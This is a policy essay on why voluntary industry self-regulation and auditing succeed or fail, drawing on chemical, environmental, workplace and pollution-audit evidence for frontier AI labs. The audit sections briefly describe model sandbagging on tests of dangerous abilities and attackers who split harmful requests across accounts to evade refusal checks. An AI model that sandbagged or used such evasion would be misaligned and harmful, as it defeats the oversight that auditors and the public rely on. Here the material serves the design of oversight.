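Firms that volunteer differ from firms that don't, a problem called self-selection. Suppose 100 careful plants have two accidents a year between them and 100 careless plants have six. If only the careful plants join a programme that does nothing, its members will have a third as many accidents as non-members. Self-selection can also hide a programme's benefit. If only the careless plants join, to improve their image, and the programme cuts their accidents from six to four, they will still have twice as many as the non-members.

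Researchers have several ways of dealing with this. They can match each member with a non-member of similar size and type, but matching misses any difference that nobody recorded, such as how conscientious a manager is. They can compare each firm before and after it joined, which removes lasting differences between firms, but a firm may have joined just when it was about to improve anyway. A "difference-in-differences" study compares the change among members with the change among non-members. If a new rule applies only to members, and their emissions then fall by 30% while non-members' fall by 25%, the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of five percentage points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Researchers can also look for an "instrument", something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other effect on its safety.

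If every frontier lab joined a scheme at once, none of the methods that need non-members would work.

### Responsible Care

America's main chemical trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The association required every member to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

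King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, about a third of which belonged to members. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of that size in the same line of business.

Members were dirtier than similar firms in 1990 and improved more slowly afterwards. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the study. The evidence that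 membership failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to non-members, in which case comparing the two groups would understate its benefits.

The programme's design explains how members could do no better than outsiders. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements, and competition law limited how far rival companies could punish one another.

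This corresponds to a detection rate of zero in the earlier formula for cheating, so honest work is never more profitable if faking is cheaper. A member benefited from any improvement in the industry's image whether or not it spent money on pollution control. The worst polluters had the most to gain, because membership made them look like everyone else. After an accident, a member could also tell a court that it had followed accepted practice, so the programme worked a little like an informal safe harbour.

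Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also received fewer planned workplace safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. A careless company could therefore join, change little and face less scrutiny than before.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed self-selection more directly in a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. One of its instruments was the situation of a firm's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates this with Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member, but the pressure would not directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner. The method would fail if Dow used techniques it had learned in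 New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

"Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution? Responsible Care in the chemical industry" found that membership in this voluntary programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to undoing more than three years of that decline.

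The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). Using an instrument based on regulatory pressure over pollution, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched similar plants instead, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents, or about 15% from the same baseline. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

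Both findings could be right, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A programme that spreads good advice can help companies prevent accidents they already want to avoid, without giving them a reason to spend money on other people's health. A similar programme for frontier labs might reduce the faults that annoy customers but do little about models that harm outsiders.

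From 2005 the association required outside certification, which should have offered a good test of whether independent checks could make a weak programme effective. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Accidents are rare at any one plant, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

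The most likely explanation is that auditors certified that a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, but did not require it to reach any particular level of emissions. A heavily polluting plant with well-kept records could pass. Members also hired their own auditors, an arrangement that researchers have tested in a randomised trial elsewhere. In *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*, the trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still presents the audits as a reason to trust the programme. The audits that Illinois will require of AI developers have a similar weakness, because each developer writes its own safety framework.

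### Performance Track

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran Performance Track from 2000 to 2009 as its flagship voluntary programme. Members promised to obey environmental law, keep a working environmental management system, consult the public, and spend three years pursuing two to four goals that went beyond the law. In return, the EPA praised them publicly, gave them low priority for routine inspections, and let some of them store hazardous waste for longer or report on air pollution less often. Members reported their own progress, and EPA staff visited about 10% of them each year.

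*Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2007) examined a random sample of 40 programme members. Thirty had completed a three-year cycle, and only two of those had met all their goals. The others had most commonly met half. On average, the 40 members had improved by 16% on the measures they had chosen, although five had got worse.

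The programme's staff replied that they had encouraged members to set ambitious goals and did not expect them to meet every one. That is a reasonable way to encourage effort, but it made the promises almost useless to the public, because members could not be removed for missing a goal. A strict pass mark would have led members to choose easy goals, as many issuers of sustainability-linked bonds appear to do. A funder could avoid both problems by paying in proportion to verified progress. If a lab promised to move 100 sensitive systems behind stronger access controls for $20 million and an inspector found that it had moved 60, it would receive $12 million.

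The EPA asked 45 members to leave for failing to report or for having inadequate management systems, but by August 2006 it had not asked any to leave for breaking environmental law. The inspector general found current significant violations in the agency's database for 20 members, about 4% of those listed. Programme staff said many of the apparent violations would disappear on closer investigation.

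Most members of the EPA's Performance Track programme had good records. Of the 35 sampled members that inspectors had visited in the previous five years, 22 had no compliance problems. Of the 27 that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than their industry's average. But the EPA had screened applicants for good compliance, so these figures mostly reflect whom it admitted. Coglianese and Nash's *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition* draws on a large survey and five pairs of similar facilities, one in the programme and one outside it. It found no sign that members systematically outperformed comparable facilities. Their *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014) concludes that members were distinguished most by their habit of reaching out to government and community groups.

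The EPA's Performance Track was only a partial test of fewer inspections as a reward. States carry out most environmental inspections, and only 11 of 57 states and territories gave members low priority for inspection, according to a count the EPA later called incomplete. Most members received little more than praise, which was probably too small a reward to justify expensive changes.

### The Voluntary Protection Programs

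The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, offers a more reliable reward than Performance Track and checks sites more rigorously. Since 1982, its Voluntary Protection Programs have exempted approved worksites from routine inspection, although inspectors still come after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. Three to five OSHA staff typically spend about four days at a site before it can join, and OSHA returns to top-level sites every three to five years.

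*OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that OSHA was much better at admitting sites than at removing them. The number of sites in the programme more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, to 2,174, while the national office gave each region targets for new members. Over roughly the same period, 32 workers died at 30 of the sites. OSHA let 17 of these 30 sites stay until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate fatalities. It placed five on conditional status for a year, and another five withdrew. Inspectors had not finished investigating the other three.

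The number of deaths does not by itself show that the sites were dangerous. If the programme covered an average of 500,000 workers over those years, about one in 100,000 died each year, compared with four or five per 100,000 nationally. The more damaging finding is that OSHA's programme files contained no record of how regional staff had responded to any of the deaths.

OSHA justified the programme by saying that members' injury rates were about 50% below their industries' averages. But sites needed below-average rates to join, so luck could explain some of the gap. In an industry with four injuries a year per 100 workers, a 50-worker site of typical safety would average six injuries over three years. It would have about a 15% chance of three or fewer, which would put its rate at least 50% below the industry average.

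The figures were also unreliable. Where GAO could compare the rates sites reported with those OSHA found on its visits, the two differed at 35% of those sites. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure workers not to report injuries. Even by the reported figures, 12% of sites had at least one three-year rate above their industry's average.

OSHA had never compared members of its Voluntary Protection Programs with similar sites outside the programme. It had paid for a survey of members, but only 34% responded and nobody checked their answers. GAO's audit therefore could not establish whether the programme made anyone safer, but it shows that a regulator with growth targets may be reluctant to remove its star members. OSHA ordered changes within three months of GAO's report, in Barab's *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*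 (2009).

### ISO 14001 and self-policing

The most favourable evidence comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's environmental effects. To be certified, a facility must set up procedures for identifying its legal duties, tracking its performance and correcting failures, and an outside auditor must approve them. Many companies seek certification to reassure customers.

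Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,700 American facilities in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government environmental rules. Law-abiding firms may be more likely to join, so they modelled each facility's decision to join along with its later compliance. The result depends on how well they modelled that decision, since a facility's motives are partly hidden. Studies of the standard's effect on pollution, rather than compliance, have reached mixed conclusions.

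One possible reason that auditing management systems helped here but not in Responsible Care is that many violations of environmental law are mistakes, such as a missed report or an expired permit, which better procedures can prevent. Cutting emissions below the legal limit usually costs money, and procedures don't give a company a reason to spend it. Government inspectors also checked legal compliance independently, so a facility that ignored its own procedures risked a penalty as well as the loss of its certificate.

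In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied how much those inspectors matter. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to see which companies improved after committing to police themselves.

Companies were more likely to keep voluntary commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment or had poor compliance records. Regular inspection of a whole industry therefore seems to encourage companies to keep voluntary promises, while forcing a promise from one company in trouble may produce only paperwork. A reward scheme for frontier labs would probably work best on labs that were already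 fairly careful, and could not replace regulation of the others.

### State cybersecurity safe harbours

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, is the closest existing law to the legal protection that some legislators have proposed for AI developers. It gives a business a defence when hackers steal personal data and the victims sue the business for inadequate security. To use the defence, the business must prove that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The defence covers tort claims (claims for wrongful harm) but not claims for breach of contract.

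Utah adopted a similar defence in 2021 and Iowa in 2023. Connecticut's 2021 law is weaker because it protects qualifying businesses only from punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation to punish serious misconduct. Texas adopted the same limited protection in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

Courts appear to apply these defences very rarely, and no prominent case has been decided on one. Most data breach lawsuits that survive the early stages end in settlements, so judges seldom consider the defences. Like the state shields proposed for AI, Ohio's law is worth little to a national company, since only about 3.5% of Americans live there. A company that used the defence would also have to show its security records to the victims' lawyers, which could reveal failures they did not know about.

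A law could improve security even if no court ever applied it, provided companies strengthened their defences to qualify. No published study is known to have shown this. Because the dates are staggered, researchers could test it by comparing businesses that operate mainly in Ohio with similar ones in neighbouring states, before and after 2018. They would need a better measure of security than the number of reported breaches, which could rise even as security improved, because businesses that monitor their systems more closely detect more intrusions.

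Under the Ohio model, a business also does not need a certificate to qualify, and no outsider reviews its security programme unless it is sued. That may be tolerable for a stolen customer list, where a court can order compensation afterwards, but it would be a poor way to reward precautions against an AI disaster that the developer could not pay for.

### What the more successful programmes had in common

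No study has changed one feature of a programme at a time, so researchers have had to infer from a few cases why programmes succeed. King, who reviews the research in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), points to impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and to pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation.

An outside check seems necessary, but Responsible Care's record after 2005 shows that it is not enough. The auditor also has to measure something close to the harm. At a frontier lab, the auditor would have to try to steal the model weights or get a dangerous answer from the model, not just confirm that the lab has a policy on each.

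The power to expel members matters because a check is ineffective if failing it has no consequences. Responsible Care expelled nobody for failing to meet its requirements, and the EPA and OSHA were reluctant to remove members with poor records. Expelling a frontier lab would be harder still, because a scheme with five members would lose a fifth of its coverage and a government that had publicly praised the lab would have to admit a mistake. A contract that automatically withheld part of the reward after each failed test would be easier to enforce than one that left officials to choose between full membership and expulsion.

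A credible regulator can partly make up for a private programme's weak enforcement power. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with INPO, the nuclear operators' peer-review institute. INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO also had advantages besides the regulator, since its members were fewer than Responsible Care's and competed less with one another.

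The need for a regulator is a reason to be wary of rewarding labs with fewer inspections. An agency uses inspections to find out whether a member still deserves its place in the programme, so reducing them makes it harder to tell which labs should keep the reward. Cheaper loans or priority in government purchasing would reward labs without reducing inspections.

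## Audits, false compliance and who pays the auditor

Companies in Responsible Care hired and paid their own auditors, as companies do in most industries. The best evidence on how this affects audits comes from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant hired an audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. On paper, a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

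Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared this system with a reformed one at 473 plants. For two years they put a random half of the plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
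- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate.

The engineers also visited some of the plants that had kept the old system. For fine particles in chimney gases, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

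The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate nearly in half.

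Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest audits changed a plant's behaviour only when the plant risked a penalty. The regulator rarely threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit, but when it found readings more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or cut off utilities over 70% of the time.

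The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. However, reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor the regulator a say in who audits whom.

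### What carries over to frontier labs

The main lesson for AI is that the same audit firm can be honest or dishonest depending on who hires it and whether anyone repeats its work. Threatening auditors with the loss of their licences achieved little in Gujarat. AI assessors face similar pressure through their fees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that assessors also need a lab's cooperation to get access to its future models, so even an unpaid assessor has a reason to soften its criticism.

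The details of the reform are harder to copy. Dozens of firms audited the plants in the experiment, and each visit took about a day. The organisations that specialise in evaluating frontier AI safety probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor may need months to understand a lab, so drawing a new auditor every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive.

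A bigger difference is that pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. An engineer in Gujarat could check a reading by taking another sample from the same pipe, then compare it with a legal limit. Nobody has an equivalent instrument or limit for AI models. A second team could repeat a lab's tests and discover that the first auditor had made up a result, but if the tests themselves missed the danger, both teams would miss it.

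Gujarat's regulator also had real enforcement power. In the year before the experiment, it cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. A voluntary scheme for AI labs would have to rely on the threat of losing the reward, so an honest audit would change little if the reward was too small to matter to the lab.

### The dispute over who hires the verifier

Weil argues in an essay for AI Frontiers that labs should not choose and pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that certify them. An IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a lab can shop around for the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of risky securities shopped among credit-rating agencies in the same way.

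Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) describes similar failures in the market for carbon credits, where project developers select and pay their own auditors, and recommends that an independent body assign them instead. The industry disputes how common such failures are. *Beyond the Headlines*, a reply from Verra, which certifies carbon projects, objects that one critical paper examined 95 projects already known to have overstated their credits, out of 2,485 on Verra's register. The objection is fair, because a sample chosen that way cannot give a failure rate, but it does not explain why auditors approved those 95.

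Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned down a building, and that it earned its authority while it answered to them. Manufacturers pay today, but a faulty toaster usually endangers the person who bought it, so customers want UL's tests to be reliable. An escaped AI model, by contrast, may harm people who were never the lab's customers.

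Weil would therefore make labs buy liability insurance and leave the checking to the insurer, which could hire the same specialists as an IVO. An IVO that earned $1 million from a lab and wrongly passed it might lose some future business, while an insurer that had sold the lab $500 million of cover could lose $500 million. Weil's model is car insurance. American insurers pay when their customers injure other people, so they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

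An insurer with money at stake may still not check carefully. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires for years because clients could move to a less demanding rival, and labs could do the same. Weil accepts that in a disaster too large for an insurer to pay for, the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. The essay therefore also calls for public oversight of the most extreme risks, and for insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

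Supporters of IVOs reply that licensing can control the conflict of interest. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours government-licensed verifiers with rules to protect their financial independence, and criticises an OpenAI proposal that would let developers retain their own auditor. Weil thinks this defence is circular, because a government expert enough to catch lenient verifiers would have little need to hand the work to them.

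The Gujarat experiment suggests that Weil's objection goes too far. Repeating only a fifth of the readings was enough, along with the other changes, to make most auditors honest. A government could likewise supervise AI verifiers with fewer experts than it would need to examine every lab itself. It would still need some people as skilled as the verifiers, and it would have to compete with the labs to hire them.

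*Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, Fathom's summary of a February 2026 workshop, also predicts that competition among IVOs will raise standards in a "race to the top". Whether it does depends on who chooses the verifier. A hospital comparing two AI products might prefer the one with the stricter certificate, if it can tell which that is. But if the law treats all licensed verifiers alike, a lab has an incentive to pick the quickest and most lenient. Panellists at the workshop said that industry demand for independent checks was still too weak, so customers are probably not pushing labs towards strict verifiers.

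The two sides are closer than they appear from this argument. Fathom wants checks for catastrophic risks to be compulsory, and concedes that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary checks. Anthropic has proposed paying evaluators from public or pooled funds. But the FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 successor to Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill, would still require the largest labs to hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), and Weil warns that under such schemes the developer would typically select and pay the verifier.

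### What an auditor can check today

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how far outsiders can rely on an audit. Its 48 authors include people on both sides of the dispute, among them Ball, Weil, Trout and a contributor from Fathom, though not every author endorses every claim. Some other authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from more auditing.

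| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off, and a few private documents | Anything the lab hides, and abilities that are hard to bring out |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training records, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
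| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, only the first level was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected the second to become feasible by the middle of the year, and thought the third and fourth might follow in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At both levels the auditor assumes that the lab is not trying to deceive it, so an audit used to decide a reward is better at catching carelessness than cheating.

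Money is not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues guess that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. Those fees are small next to the $100 million assumed earlier for an audit and related work. Most of that sum would have to cover the lab's staff time and whatever the lab had to build or fix to pass.

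How much an auditor can confirm depends on what the lab has promised. A promise to publish a document is the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the document. A specific security control, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights, is the next easiest. An auditor with access to the lab's systems can inspect the settings and then try to copy the weights with only one approval. The result is clear, at least for the machines the auditor knows about.

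A promise to test models properly before release is harder to check. The auditor has to confirm that the tested model is the one the lab released, repeat a sample of the tests, and look for signs that the lab reported only favourable results. It also has to consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A level 2 auditor can look inside the model for evidence of sandbagging, but Brundage and colleagues still list it among behaviours that are difficult to detect.

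No auditor can confirm that a model is safe. If a model behaves well in 1,000 tests drawn at random from the requests it will receive, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of cases. For a model that handles 100 million requests a day, that could still mean about 300,000 failures daily. Real tests provide weaker assurance because they are not random samples of future requests, and attackers look for unusual requests that nobody tested. Even at level 4, the auditor could verify that the lab had kept to agreed restrictions, but could not prove that those restrictions were enough to make the model safe.

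### How a lab could pass without becoming safer

Compliance theatre can occur even when the auditor is honest. A lab can narrow the audit's scope by submitting its best-protected product for inspection while its staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards. The tests themselves can also be too narrow. Many assessors check whether a model refuses harmful requests, but a model that passes every test of single conversations could still help an attacker who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts. According to Brundage and colleagues, academic researchers demonstrated this technique before people found it in real use.

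A lab that knows the tests in advance can prepare for them without fixing the underlying problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and run the engine more cleanly during it. An AI developer could get a similar result by training a model on questions that resemble the auditor's, even without meaning to cheat. Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have switched on its pollution controls for the day.

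Auditors can produce a report without doing the checks it describes. Before the Gujarat experiment, auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of collecting samples and analysing them in a laboratory, so auditors were probably reporting at least some readings they had never taken. In AI, a published safety framework is evidence that the lab wrote one, and a funder that paid for the document would learn little about what the lab does. Outside reviewers with deep access have found gaps in safeguards that a lab's published documents did not show.

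A certificate can also go out of date, because labs constantly retrain their models, give them new tools or adjust their filters, and any of these changes can make an old test result misleading. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have sometimes released changes before giving outside assessors the access they would need to update their findings. A certificate should therefore name the version and settings it covers and lapse when the lab makes a major change, though there is no agreement yet on which changes are major.

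### Pooled payment and random assignment

Paying auditors from a common pool would remove the lab's power to withhold the fee, and it need not be expensive. Annual $5 million audits of five labs would cost $25 million in total, about 0.04% of the yearly revenue of a single lab that takes in $17 billion a quarter. Insurers, regulators or large business customers could also pay. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to make progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026, but recommend no particular one because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few tests.

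The pool must also be independent of the labs. If their trade association ran it, auditors would still have reason to keep the labs happy. Even with an independent pool, auditors would depend on a few clients. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor that worked only for five frontier labs, with equal fees, would get 20% from each. It could reduce that share by also auditing smaller AI companies.

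Random assignment stops a lab from choosing a lenient auditor, provided the lab cannot keep rejecting names until it gets one it likes. Random assignment would be hard to arrange because few people are qualified, and many of them own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the lab they audit, but let other specialists take part if they disclose their holdings. It might work to draw a lead auditor at random from an approved list for a three-year term and let that auditor hire the specialists.

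After the 2008 crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to design an alternative to letting debt issuers choose and pay their rating agencies. A plan for an independent commission to select the agencies made little progress, largely because it was so hard to measure which agencies did good work. A body that assigned AI auditors would face the same difficulty. It could begin by choosing at random among auditors who met basic requirements, but it would eventually need some way to remove the bad ones.

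### Rechecks

Rechecks can measure an auditor's work. With only five labs, repeating one audit in five would leave four labs unchecked each year, so it would be better to repeat a fifth of the tests within every audit. Suppose an audit has 200 tests and the auditor has falsified ten. A second team that repeated 40 tests at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. The auditor must not know which tests the second team will choose.

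Repeating a weak test can miss the same faults again, so a supervisor could also plant faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a supervisor could give the auditor a copy of a model with a dangerous behaviour hidden in it. If the auditor found seven of ten planted faults, the supervisor would have a rough estimate of the detection rate on which the honesty condition depends, and could pay the auditor a bonus for a high rate. But real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, especially if nobody has thought of them yet.

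### Taking back the reward

Clawback means making a lab repay the reward if a later check shows that it did not keep its promise. In the earlier example without a fine, a checker had to catch 36% of cheats to make faking compliance for a $250 million reward unprofitable. One check that caught 15% would not be enough. If two later checks each had the same 15% chance of catching the lab, and it had to repay everything if either caught it, the overall chance of catching it would rise to about 39%. This works only if the checks differ, because a trick that fools the first auditor will probably fool the next two if they run the same tests.

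Some rewards are easier to take back than others. A government can recover a tax credit and a lender can raise an interest rate, but legal protection is much harder to undo once a court has dismissed a victim's case. Legislators could reduce this problem by making the protection depend on an accurate certificate, so that a victim could defeat it by proving that the lab had misled the auditor. A funder could avoid having to recover money by holding back part of the reward until the later checks were complete.

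### Making auditors liable

Auditors might also be more careful if people harmed by a false report could sue them. In 2025 several business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that AI auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. The groups were opposing a different auditing bill, but the principle is reasonable, since an auditor that faces no penalty for errors has less reason to spend money preventing them.

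Liability has limited force against a small auditor. If a firm with $20 million in assets wrongly certified a lab that went on to cause $50 billion of damage, it could pay for at most 0.04% of that damage. Requiring the firm to carry insurance would help victims a little more and give the insurer a reason to examine the firm's methods. But auditors who feared ruin over an honest mistake might refuse to work on frontier models, or hedge their conclusions so heavily that their audits were useless.

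Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. A sensible rule would hold auditors liable for reporting tests they did not run or hiding results they knew about, but not for missing a danger that no available test could find. Making lead auditors personally responsible may also help. Studies of financial auditing have found better results when lead auditors must sign their findings, and Illinois's SB 315 will require such a signature from 2028.
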